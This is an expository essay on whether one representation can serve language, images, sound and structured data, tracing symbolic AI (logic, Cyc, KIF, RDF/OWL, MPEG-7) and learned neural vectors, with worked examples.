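# Symbols, neural networks and the search for one representation of language, images, sound and structured data

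## What a representation is, and four things a common formalism could mean

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a machine can hold information about the world in a form it can use. Researchers have disagreed about that form since the 1950s. One camp writes knowledge down as explicit symbols, much as a logician or a database designer would. The other trains neural networks, which store knowledge as learned numbers. Researchers within both camps also disagree about whether one scheme can serve language, images, sound and structured data (tables, databases, graphs and other data with explicit fields and links), or whether each of these data types needs its own. The technical literature usually calls data types "modalities".

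Several of the large models of 2026 take in and produce both text and pictures, which settles part of the second question. How much it settles depends first on what we mean by a representation, and then on what we mean by a common scheme.

### Data plus operations

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, treat a representation as data structures together with the programs that operate on them to make new inferences. People tend to forget the programs, but marks on paper or in a computer's memory have strengths and weaknesses only once a person or program works on them.

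Marr (1982) points out in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes the rest into the background, where it may be hard to recover. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals show at a glance whether a number is a power of ten but not whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Multiplication is routine in both but difficult in Roman numerals.

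A representation also has to stand for something. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What Is a Knowledge Representation?*, distinguish a graph, which is only a data structure of nodes and links, from a semantic network, whose nodes and links correspond to things in the world. This correspondence constrains the network's structure. A graph may contain loops anywhere, but a network of family relations cannot have a loop in its parent links, because nobody is their own ancestor.

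A formalism is a general scheme for writing representations, such as first-order logic or the vectors in a neural network. According to the encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Representation*, a formalism needs a precisely defined syntax, a useful semantics and an inference procedure that a computer can run in reasonable time. Neural networks fit this definition somewhat loosely, since nobody fixes in advance what each number in a vector means.

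### One red cup, four ways

Take the fact that a red cup stands on a table. In first-order logic it becomes:

∃x ∃y (Cup(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ Table(y) ∧ On(x, y))

The formula means that there are an x and a y such that x is a cup, x is red, y is a table and x is on y. Inference from this is easy. Dropping any of the four conditions leaves a true statement, so it follows that something red exists. Given the rule that if x is on y then y is under x, a program can derive that a table is under a cup without knowing what a cup is. "Not", "or" and "every" each take a symbol or two to express. But the formula leaves out the shade of red, the cup's distance from the table's edge and the direction of its handle, and somebody has to invent a predicate before any of these can be included.

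A database would hold the same fact as a row:

| id | kind | colour | stands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | cup | red | 4 |
| 4 | table | brown | floor |

Counting, sorting and filtering are now trivial, so it is easy to find every red object or everything on object 4. Kanerva (1997) observes that in a record with fields, what a bit refers to depends on its position. The entry "4" in the last column refers to object 4, a table, but it would mean something else in a column of prices. This format has no place for information that doesn't belong in one of its columns. For example, "Either the cup or the bowl is red" is an ordinary thought, but it is awkward to express as a row.

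A 640 by 480 photograph of the scene is a grid of 307,200 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue light. It records the exact shade at each point and which points are next to each other. It also records the handle, the shadow and the grain of the wood without anyone having to choose to include them. But none of the 921,600 numbers stands for the cup, and finding the cup is hard. Marr recounts how machine vision researchers discovered that the edges most important for three-dimensional shape often leave no usable trace in the brightness of the image. A photograph is also a poor way to record that something is absent, because a picture of a bare table is equally a picture of no cup, no bowl and no cat.

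The last version is a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a trained network computes from the sentence or from the photograph: (0.12, −0.87, 0.05, …). What it makes easy is comparison. For two vectors u and v, the quantity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction, and a well-trained network gives "a crimson mug on a desk" a vector close to that of the red cup on the table. Reading the list by eye is hopeless, since no single entry need mean "red". Whether the vector keeps a cup on a table apart from a table on a cup is something one has to test.

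Larkin and Simon call two representations informationally equivalent if each could be constructed from the other. They call them computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. The four cups are not informationally equivalent, since the photograph is of one particular cup and the formula is true of millions of scenes. A list of x and y coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent, because people see a peak or a break at once on the graph but have to search for it in the list.

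### Symbols, patterns and transformers

The formula and the database row are symbolic representations, which are discrete expressions built from reusable parts according to explicit rules. "Cup" can appear in any number of other formulas and makes the same contribution to each. The vector is a distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines this as a scheme in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A network can also use local representations, with one unit per thing, so not every neural representation is distributed. The photograph is neither symbolic nor distributed, because its numbers have no rules of combination and each pixel stands only for its own spot.

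Hinton and colleagues explain how distributed patterns let a network generalize without added rules. In their example, a network makes small changes to many connections as it learns that chimpanzees like onions. The pattern for gorillas overlaps with the pattern for chimpanzees, so the same changes raise the network's estimate of how likely gorillas are to like onions. A network with one unit per animal would need an extra mechanism to generalize this way.

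Connectionism is the approach that builds intelligence from networks of such units. Each unit computes an activation value from the signals it receives and passes the result on. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the resulting pattern of activation, and learning consists of changing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a negative weight means that one unit inhibits another. In *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003) contrast this approach with symbolic AI, in which single symbols carry meaning and many explicit rules govern the computation. In a network, only patterns over many units carry meaning, and one or a few mathematical rules with adjustable numbers govern the computation. Eliasmith and Bechtel reject analog versus digital as a summary of the contrast because connectionist models almost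 always use digital numbers.

Most large models today are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a sequence of tokens. A token is one unit of the sequence, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Its embedding is the vector that represents it inside the model. The vector for a whole sentence or image is also called an embedding.

Suppose the sequence is "a red cup stands on a table". The model replaces each token with its embedding and adds information about its position. The next step is called attention. The model multiplies each embedding xᵢ by three learned matrices to get three more vectors, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It scores every token j for its relevance to token i as qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. It converts the scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and uses them to blend the values into the sum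 Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. Another learned matrix transforms this sum, and the model adds the result to xᵢ. The vector for "cup" can therefore take in information from the vector for "red". (In models that generate text, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.) A small network then processes each vector separately. Attention and this small network together make one layer, and large models stack dozens of layers before they turn the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The arithmetic is the same whether the embeddings came from words, image patches or sound, so engineers could try the same design on all of them.

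### From 1956 to 2026

Both approaches are as old as the field. Eliasmith and Bechtel recount that on 11 September 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, and that Nathaniel Rochester and three colleagues presented a simulated network of neurons at the same symposium. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network that learned to recognize letters, followed in 1958. Symbolic AI then dominated for about 25 years. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of perceptrons reduced interest in networks. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered questions about simulated blocks around 1970, and in 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that symbol systems have the necessary and sufficient means for intelligence.

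Neural networks came back in the mid-1980s with backpropagation, a rule for training several layers of connections, and with the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes of 1986. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn answered in 1988 that connectionism could not explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, took off in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. In *Looking back, looking ahead*, Goel (2021) judged that connectionism had become the dominant paradigm in AI and found that the arguments of the day largely repeated those of the 1980s.

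Also in 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which matches images with text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from models of November 2023 such as CogVLM, which took in pictures and answered in text, to AnyGPT and Chameleon in 2024, which also produced pictures. A unified multimodal model is a single model that both interprets and generates more than one data type. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind presented the video generator Gemini Omni as a step towards producing any output from any input, according to ETtoday's *Gemini Omni登場！主打「萬物生成」、影片生成支援語音互動編輯* (2026). In October the company Reka previewed a network of 19 billion weights that handles text, images, video and robot actions (*Rho-1*, 2026).

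### Four claims under one name

"A common formalism" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may not support another.

*Common expression* is the claim that one formalism can express any content. It is the easiest of the four to grant. The photograph of the cup can be written in logic without loss, as 307,200 formulas such as Pixel(212, 90, 201, 34, 28), each giving a column, a row and three colour values, but this makes the cup no easier to find. Both camps can accept the claim, since both kinds of system are universal computers in principle, as Eliasmith and Bechtel point out, and a network could implement a symbol system. The choice between two representations can still matter when one formalism expresses both. Larkin and Simon took a problem about weights and pulleys and wrote its verbal statement and its diagram as symbolic expressions, the first ordered in a sequence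 and the second indexed by location. Solving the problem from the diagram took considerably less search.

*Common input format* is the claim that all data types can enter and leave one model as the same kind of object, which today means tokens or their embeddings. *Common parameters* is the claim that the same learned weights can process every data type well. A model can have a common format without common parameters. In many of the models that An and colleagues survey, a separate neural network, the encoder, first turns each picture or sound into vectors and passes them to a central network. The central network handles one kind of vector, but weights used only for images have already done much of the processing of each picture. An and colleagues contrast this with "early fusion", in which every data type enters a single shared space from the start.

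Rho-1 needs careful labelling because a common token format does not determine how many sets of weights process the tokens. Reka describes text, vision and robot actions as tokens within one context window, the stretch of sequence that a model works on at a time. Its diagram of the network shows one stream for understanding and another for generation, with shared attention between them. Shared weights do require a common format at the point where data reaches them, because they can only process input in a shape that fits them.

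*Common content* is the claim that the same thing gets the same internal representation whichever data type it came from. The photograph of the red cup and the sentence about it would then produce the same vector, or nearly so. CLIP partly achieves this without common parameters, because OpenAI trained one network on images and another on captions so that matching pairs would get similar vectors. A single network could also use the same weights for every data type and still lack common content, if it represented photographs and sentences in separate regions of the vector space with nothing connecting the two representations of the red cup.

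### Unifiers and pluralists in both camps

Whether someone prefers symbols or networks does not determine whether they want a single formalism. Pylyshyn argued in 1973 that all internal representations in the mind are propositional, or sentence-like. Simon was also strongly committed to symbols, but he and Larkin set out to explain why people are right to want diagrams too. Davis and colleagues see a place for more than one formalism even among symbolic ones. They compare two programs for medical diagnosis. MYCIN used rules that link symptoms to diseases, while INTERNIST matched the patient against frames, which are descriptions of typical cases. They argue that each choice draws attention to some aspects of medicine and away from the rest.

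The connectionists divide in the same way. Hinton and colleagues expected a system with distributed representations to need different modules for mental images and for sentence structures. They also saw distributed patterns as one way of implementing semantic networks, not as an alternative to them. Forty years later, An and colleagues' ideal is a single transformer that treats all data types as equivalent tokens, and Reka argues for one foundation instead of a patchwork of narrow models.

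Goel also objects to the two labels, arguing that the camps differ less in notation than in where they think intelligence comes from. The symbolic camp attributes it to knowledge and reasoning, the other to associations learned from large amounts of data. This fairly describes the camps' temperaments, but it leaves the question of format open, since a system can learn symbolic rules from data and an engineer can set a network's weights by hand.

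These disagreements have produced four positions. The first is that a machine should represent everything it knows in a single symbolic language, usually some version of logic. The second is that it should use learned vectors for everything, including text, pictures and databases. The third, pluralism, is that it should keep several representations and choose among them according to the task. The fourth is that it should be a neuro-symbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit symbolic components such as a logic or a programming language. This requires two formalisms and translation between them.

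## The case for one symbolic language

Anyone who wants a single symbolic language for all knowledge has to show that intelligence works on symbols and that one language is better than several. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the best-known argument for symbols. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes argued that the symbols should form sentences of logic, whichever sense the information came through.

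### The physical symbol system hypothesis

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures built from symbols. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The machine can interpret an expression that designates a process it can carry out. In a payroll program, for example, "employee 17" designates a person because what the program does depends on facts about her, and "raise salary by 5%" is an expression the program can interpret.

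Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organized to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon compare the hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, short qualitative laws that give researchers a kind of thing to look for. They call the hypothesis an empirical claim and say that it could be false.

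Many early cognitive scientists accepted the hypothesis that symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and Eliasmith and Bechtel give several reasons. Symbol systems are universal computers, so they can compute whatever a brain computes, provided that brains compute only computable functions. Noam Chomsky had argued that using a grammar takes this kind of computing power, and Jerry Fodor had argued that thought itself is a language. Pylyshyn's views on mental images and the structure of thought are also in line with the hypothesis. It also fits the way people ordinarily explain behavior by beliefs and desires. The argument from universal computers supports only the claim that symbol systems are sufficient, and it doesn't show how to find the right program. The claim that they are necessary is riskier, because one generally intelligent machine that wasn't a symbol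 system would refute it.

Newell and Simon add that a symbol may designate any expression. The symbol for the red cup could therefore point to a sentence, a grid of pixels or a row in a database. But a machine that used ten languages internally would still be a physical symbol system, so the case for using only one needs a separate argument.

### Why the language should be logic

In 1959, McCarthy proposed the advice taker, a program whose behaviour people would improve just by telling it things. It would work out the immediate consequences itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1990) restates the reasons for expressing such a program's knowledge as sentences of logic. Whoever supplies a fact doesn't need to know how the program works or whether it will use the fact. One fact can also serve many purposes, because a program can combine it with other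 facts and derive what follows. McCarthy calls this "neutrality of purpose". He compares the alternative, altering a program or its database directly, to "education by brain surgery".

Logic also makes it safe to add facts one at a time. Write A ⊢ p for "p follows from the set of sentences A". Then:

if A ⊢ p and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ p

A conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added, because the original proof still works. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

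McCarthy uses a can of bacteria to show why the language should be rich. Suppose that a container is sterile if every bacterium in it is dead, that anything in a hot container is hot, and that a hot bacterium is dead. Prolog, a programming language based on a restricted part of logic, can check whether a hot can is sterile only by going through a list of the bacteria in it. A program that uses full first-order logic can reason about an arbitrary bacterium and conclude that the can is sterile without such a list.

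In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) allow a reasoning program to store a picture as an array of dots and an utterance as a digitized sound wave. They ask only that logical sentences dominate. The program should have sentences that describe what information about the world each of its other data structures contains and what each of its subroutines does. It should also hold its goals and its beliefs about cause and effect as sentences. This position is more moderate and more defensible than requiring every pixel to be written in logic.

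The benefit shows when information from different sources has to be combined. Suppose that a program has analysed a photograph of Ann drinking from the red cup. A safety leaflet contains the sentence "Anyone who drinks from a lead-glazed cup takes in lead." The manufacturer's database has a row for cup 17 with "lead" in the column for glaze. In logic these become:

- from the photograph: DrinksFrom(ann, c17)
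- from the leaflet: ∀p ∀c (DrinksFrom(p, c) ∧ Glaze(c, lead) → TakesIn(p, lead))
- from the database: Glaze(c17, lead)

The leaflet's rule holds for every p and c, so the program can substitute Ann for p and cup 17 for c. The photograph and the database supply the two conditions, and the program concludes TakesIn(ann, lead), which none of the three sources contains. If a doctor later adds the rule that anyone who takes in lead needs a blood test, the program will conclude that Ann needs one, without any change to the camera software, the leaflet or the database.

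The inference is easy because the hard work was done beforehand, when another program recognized Ann and the act of drinking, and someone established that the cup in the photograph is the cup in row 17.

Monotonicity can also be a drawback. If we learned that cup 17 has a sealed plastic lining, we would withdraw the conclusion about Ann, but in classical logic it would still follow from the rule as written. From the late 1970s, McCarthy, Raymond Reiter and others therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a rule holds by default until something contradicts it. These logics are closer to common sense, but adding facts is less safe because a new fact can overturn an old conclusion.

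McCarthy acknowledged that in 1990 a database of general facts that any program could use was "still a goal". Most working systems used narrow facts that other programs could not reuse, and general theorem provers tended to produce many useless conclusions before they reached the one wanted.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat had begun to build such a database, Cyc, in 1984. In *Semantics for Interoperable Systems*, an annotated history of efforts to give computer systems a shared meaning, Sowa calls Cyc the largest and most detailed formal ontology and reasoning system in the world. An ontology here is a defined vocabulary of the kinds of things there are and the relations between them. Lenat's staff used CycL, a language that extends first-order logic, to write down what an encyclopedia leaves out because everybody knows it, such as that people who have died stay dead. To keep contradictory statements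 apart, Ramanathan Guha divided the knowledge into "microtheories" based on McCarthy's theory of contexts. Dracula can be a vampire in the microtheory for a novel even though vampires don't exist in the one for ordinary life.

The obvious objection is the labor of writing all this by hand. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and assertions, had taken well over 1,000 person-years, and was still unfinished. Lenat replied that once people had written enough of the knowledge by hand, Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Cyc did learn to help with its own expansion, but never enough for people to stop adding to it by hand.

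Cyc also departed from the ideal of one language. General inference over millions of sentences was too slow, so the engineers added special-purpose reasoning modules, each with its own data structures, for matters such as time and class membership. By 2023 there were more than a thousand. People still stated facts in CycL, the common language, but the system did much of its reasoning in other forms.

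Cyc found paying users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to turn doctors' questions into searches of patient records. Lenat's company, Cycorp, withdrew the free version, OpenCyc, in 2017, and Lenat died in 2023. Cyc survived as a commercial product but did not become the shared foundation for AI that Lenat had wanted.

### The Knowledge Interchange Format

If knowledge takes a lot of work to write, one answer is to write it once and share it. Neches, Fikes and colleagues complained in *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* (1991) that almost every new system needed a new knowledge base built from scratch, even in fields such as medicine where several teams had already done the work. With money from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and other funders, they set up working groups to fix this. One group designed a common language, the Knowledge Interchange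 Format (KIF). *Knowledge Interchange Format Version 3.0 Reference Manual* (Genesereth and Fikes, 1992) lists McCarthy and Hayes among the collaborators.

KIF was first-order logic in a plain-text notation, with additions for numbers, sets, definitions and statements about other statements. The red cup would be:

(exists (?x ?y) (and (cup ?x) (red ?x) (table ?y) (on ?x ?y)))

KIF's designers meant it for exchanging knowledge between programs, not for use inside them. Neches and colleagues wrote that no single representation is best for all problems, nor is one likely to be. One program would translate its knowledge into KIF, and another would translate that into whatever form suited its own work. NCITS's *Knowledge Interchange Format* (1998), a draft by a US standards committee, compares KIF to PostScript, the language word processors use to describe pages to printers. To translate directly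 among ten representation languages, engineers would need translators in both directions for 45 pairs of languages. KIF would reduce this to ten pairs, each consisting of one of the languages and KIF.

Ginsberg (1991) criticized the plan in *Knowledge Interchange Format: The KIF of Death*, published in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. He questioned whether a standard was practical, gave philosophical arguments against it, sketched a deliberately simple alternative and proposed experiments to test the idea. According to Sowa, Ginsberg wanted a foundation in first-order logic, with methods for extending it to other kinds of meaning. Sowa recalls that many people in the project were annoyed, while others agreed that the language needed more expressive power.

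The project's defenders answered with experiments. *The DARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort*, a 1992 progress report by Patil, Fikes and colleagues, describes Designworld, in which eighteen programs on six machines designed, built and repaired small electronic circuits and exchanged messages in KIF. In another trial, four existing engineering systems used KIF to simulate a small robot arm together. KIF did what these projects needed, but Patil and colleagues admit that the experiments had not yet made severe demands on it. They also say that whether anyone can specify a generally useful common language is still open to debate.

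Patil and colleagues found that translating into KIF was fairly easy, but that translating out of it is intractable in general, because one proposition has many equivalent forms. "If it is a cup, it is fragile" means the same as "It is not both a cup and not fragile", and a translator that looks for "if" will miss the second version. A more expressive common language has more of these variants. They hoped that incomplete methods, with help from a person, would be good enough in most cases.

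A shared grammar also does not create a shared vocabulary. Neches and colleagues give the example of one knowledge base that divides objects into physical and abstract, and another that divides them into decomposable objects, nondecomposable objects, conscious beings and non-conscious things. Both could be written in correct KIF and still be very hard to merge, so Neches and colleagues set up a separate working group on shared ontologies.

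The 1998 draft never became an American standard. Its grammar also lacked the operator for default rules that the 1992 version had. *Interlingua*, a set of slides presenting a rule language meant to complement KIF, lists among KIF's major limitations that it is monotonic and cannot handle conflicts or set priorities. KIF survives mainly through its descendants. *Standard Upper Ontology Knowledge Interchange Format* describes one of them, designed for a large general ontology called SUMO.

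### RDF, OWL and Common Logic

The most widely used descendants of this work are on the web. According to Sowa, Guha left Cyc and in 1995 joined Apple, where he designed a simple subset of logic that people could draw as a network. He then moved to Netscape and, with Tim Bray, produced a version for web pages that became the Resource Description Framework (RDF). An RDF statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (cup17, standsOn, table4). Each name can be a web address, so two databases can refer to the same cup without confusion. RDF has no "not" and no "or". The Web Ontology Language (OWL), which the World Wide Web Consortium approved in 2004, adds ways to say that every mug is a cup, that nothing is both a cup and a table, or that a cup has exactly one manufacturer.

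Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, proposed a "Semantic Web" in February 2000. It centred on a "unifying language for classical logic" that would support KIF, Prolog and several stronger logics. Sowa notes that this language dominates the project's diagram in 2000, is a modest box by 2001, and in 2005 is drawn smaller than the logics it was supposed to unify. Guha and Hayes wrote a general semantics for it in 2003, but it did not become an official recommendation because OWL's designers wanted something less expressive.

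Their reason was that a reasoner for the main version of OWL can always finish with a correct yes or no, which is impossible for full first-order logic. The restrictions that make this possible also prevent OWL from expressing some simple ideas. It can express the rule about lead-glazed cups, but not "people who rent their home from their employer", which requires the employer and the landlord to be the same unnamed individual. Sowa thinks this is a bad trade because a weaker language doesn't make any given problem faster to solve and only makes some problems impossible to state. He is right about any single problem, but a hospital that runs a reasoner over thousands of definitions written by other people may value a guarantee that covers all of them.

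Sowa also had a stake in the matter, since he helped to create the more expressive alternative. Common Logic became the international standard ISO/IEC 24707 in 2007 and merged KIF with conceptual graphs, Sowa's own diagram notation for logic. It provides several notations with one shared semantics, and it lets people make general statements about relations as well as objects. The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, used it in 2013 to define the meaning of part of UML, a diagram language for software design. The US Department of Defense paid for an extension that could carry knowledge between Cyc, the web languages and other systems, but the money stopped after two years, and most of the project's documents have since disappeared from the web. ISO published a second edition of Common Logic in 2018. It remains a language for specialists who need to state definitions exactly. (In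 mathematics, the proof language Lean now has a far larger following.)

RDF and OWL have done much better. Biologists and medical terminologists use OWL to keep large vocabularies consistent, and Wikidata publishes its facts in RDF. Search engines use Schema.org, a simple RDF-compatible vocabulary they launched in 2011, to find prices, opening hours and recipes on ordinary web pages. Schema.org succeeded because it requires little of the people who use it. Sowa contrasts its "weak" semantics, which is enough to find information, with the detailed axioms that a system like Cyc needs to reason. Thomas Gruber, who co-wrote the 1991 manifesto with Neches and colleagues, wrote on his web page about it that its layers "survived somewhat scathed" in the Semantic Web.

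### MPEG-7 and the semantic gap

None of these languages offered much for representing pictures and sound. The NCITS draft allows images, audio and video in KIF, written as a # sign, a length, the letter q and then that many arbitrary characters. A program could therefore include a photograph and state who took it in the same language, but it could not infer anything from the characters that encoded the image.

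The Moving Picture Experts Group, the committee behind the MPEG video formats, tried to do better with MPEG-7, which became an international standard in 2002. MPEG-7 is an XML format for describing images, sound and video. Some of the descriptions are measurements that a program can compute. For example, the program computes an "edge histogram" by dividing a picture into a 4 by 4 grid and counting five kinds of edge in each cell (vertical, horizontal, the two diagonals, and edges without a clear direction), which gives 80 numbers. Other measurements cover colour, texture, shape, movement and the rise and fall of a melody. MPEG-7 can also record statements about people, objects, events and places, such as "a red cup stands on a table", but at the time a person usually had to type these in.

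Researchers in image retrieval call the gap between the two kinds of description the semantic gap. In a 2000 survey, Arnold Smeulders and four colleagues described it as the mismatch between the information a program can extract from an image and what the image means to a user in a given situation. A search for a red cup by colour and edges might well return a red postbox and miss the same cup photographed from above in poor light. MPEG-7 gave engineers a standard way to record the label "cup", but it did not include a method for recognising a cup in an image.

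XML also specifies the layout of a description but not its meaning, so two archives could describe the same scene in different but valid ways. From 2001, Jane Hunter and others rewrote parts of MPEG-7 in the web's ontology languages so that programs could reason with it. Broadcasters adopted some of MPEG-7's formats through TV-Anytime, a standard for programme guides, but MPEG-7 never became the usual way to describe pictures on the web.

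A defender of logic can reply that the semantic gap is a problem of perception, which any system that answers questions about pictures has to solve. This reply is good but incomplete. A modern neural network can extract DrinksFrom(ann, c17) from the photograph of Ann, and the rest of the inference then works as McCarthy intended.

But the reply leaves the knowledge of what cups look like outside the common language. McCarthy and Hayes noticed this problem in 1969, writing that ordinary language can't adequately express what people know about recognizing a particular face. A richer logic doesn't obviously help, since nobody can state the rules for recognizing one. Eliasmith and Bechtel explain that recognizing sights, sounds and smells depends on statistical regularities that symbolic representations are generally not sensitive to. They add that symbolic systems learn mostly by grouping symbols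 they already have, which doesn't explain where a new symbol comes from.

MPEG-7 itself has moved towards neural networks. In 2019 ISO published a part of the standard that describes video partly with features computed by neural networks, and in 2022 it published another that defines a format for compressing such networks.

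## The case for learned vectors

Nobody can write down the rules for recognizing a cup, but a neural network can learn to recognize one from labelled photographs. Similarly, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton began *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the 1986 volumes, by observing that computers were already quicker and more precise than people, yet people were far better at picking out objects in a natural scene, understanding language and recalling what they needed, and they improved with practice. Supporters of learned vectors argue that methods that can learn what a cup looks like can also learn language, facts and the contents of a database, so that nobody needs to write the knowledge by hand.

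### Similar things, similar vectors

The main attraction of distributed representations is that what a network learns about one thing carries over to similar things. A small example shows how. Give four objects these vectors:

| Object | Vector | Cosine with cup |
|---|---|---|
| cup | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 |
| mug | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| plate | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| dog | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine between any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For cup and mug it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

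Suppose that a network has to estimate whether people drink from an object. It has a weight for each of the three entries, and its estimate for an object with vector x is w · x. The weights start at zero. After each example with correct answer t (1 for yes, 0 for no), the network changes its weights by

Δw = (t − w · x) x

We train the network on a cup, with the answer yes. The weights become (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the estimate for the cup rises to 1. The estimate for every other object rises by its similarity to the cup, reaching 0.96 for the mug and 0.80 for the plate and staying at 0 for the dog. The network is therefore right about the mug, although it was not trained on one.

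The network is wrong about plates, so we show it a plate with the answer no. The estimate for the plate drops to 0, but the estimate for the cup also falls, to 0.36. If we keep alternating the cup and the plate, the weights settle at about (0, 1.67, 0). The estimates are then 1 for the cup, 0 for the plate and the dog, and 1.33 for the mug, which we can read as a confident yes. The network now relies only on the second entry, which separates cups and mugs from plates.

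Hinton and colleagues describe the same kind of correction in their ape example. If the network learns that gibbons and orangutans, unlike chimpanzees, don't like onions, the corrections cancel the part of the change that applies to all apes, and the liking for onions stays tied to what is particular to chimpanzees. When facts are unrelated, this carry-over from one to another does harm, and researchers call it interference.

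Distributed patterns also let a network recall something from a partial description. Someone who hears "an actor, intelligent, a politician" can often name the person, even if part of the description is wrong. A conventional computer needs the record's location or has to search for it, whereas a network given part of a pattern settles into the learned pattern that fits best. Hinton and colleagues point out that an inactive pattern exists nowhere in the network, since the connections re-create it each time. There is therefore no sharp line between remembering something and making up something plausible.

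These patterns are economical too, for a reason that most people find surprising. Suppose that each unit responds to anything within a distance r of its own preferred value. One would expect small zones to give the most precise code. Hinton and colleagues show that with n units and k properties to encode, the accuracy a behaves as

a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

In "coarse coding", each unit responds to edges within a zone. The zones overlap, so each edge falls into many of them, and the combination of active units identifies it. A short edge in three-dimensional space has six properties, including its position and direction, so doubling the radius of the zones makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times more accurate. Coarse coding fails if many edges are close together, because it becomes unclear which units are responding to which edge.

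We chose the vectors in the cup example by hand, as researchers did in many early demonstrations. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network to learn them instead. He turned two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, into statements such as "Penelope has-husband Christopher". Each person entered the network as a single active unit, so every pair of people was equally similar at the start. Hinton trained the network with backpropagation, which compares the network's answer with the correct one and works backwards through the layers to adjust every weight. During training, the network developed its own pattern for each person, with units that tracked nationality and generation, although none of the statements mentioned either. Hinton held back four of the 104 statements for testing, and the network got all four right in one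 run and three in another.

### From family trees to every data type

The family trees were symbolic statements, and the network turned them into vectors without anyone's help. The argument for doing this with everything has four steps:

1. A program can turn any digital input into vectors.
2. One training method can adjust the whole system, whatever the vectors stand for.
3. The system can learn the links between sight, sound and word from examples, so nobody has to code them.
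4. General methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of one field.

A program can turn any digital input into vectors, because a digital file is already a list of numbers. This shows that language, images, sound and structured data can be expressed in a common form, which was hardly in doubt. Backpropagation works on any network whose error changes smoothly with its weights. The arithmetic is the same whether the error concerns a word or a pixel, but a good result is not guaranteed.

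Neural networks have learned to link different types of data where paired examples are plentiful. CLIP learned to match photographs with captions because the web is full of captioned photographs. Extending this approach to touch, smell or the forces in a robot's joints assumes that enough paired examples exist or will exist, which is uncertain.

The argument also assumes that a system built on vectors can reason. Marvin Minsky doubted this in *Logical vs. Analogical*, where he called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". By 2025 language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence against his view, though the models do much of their reasoning by writing out words and formulas.

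The last step, about computation, is the largest bet, and most of the case for a single formalism rests on it.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform others by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then stalls, and somebody else overtakes them with search or learning on a larger scale.

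The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once searched images for edges and cylinders, but have since dropped those methods for deep learning.

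This is good evidence against hand-built knowledge but weaker evidence for vectors. Sutton gives search as much credit as learning, and the chess program of 1997 searched through explicit positions according to explicit rules, like a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense. He also says that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Their designers have therefore built in an assumption about pictures.

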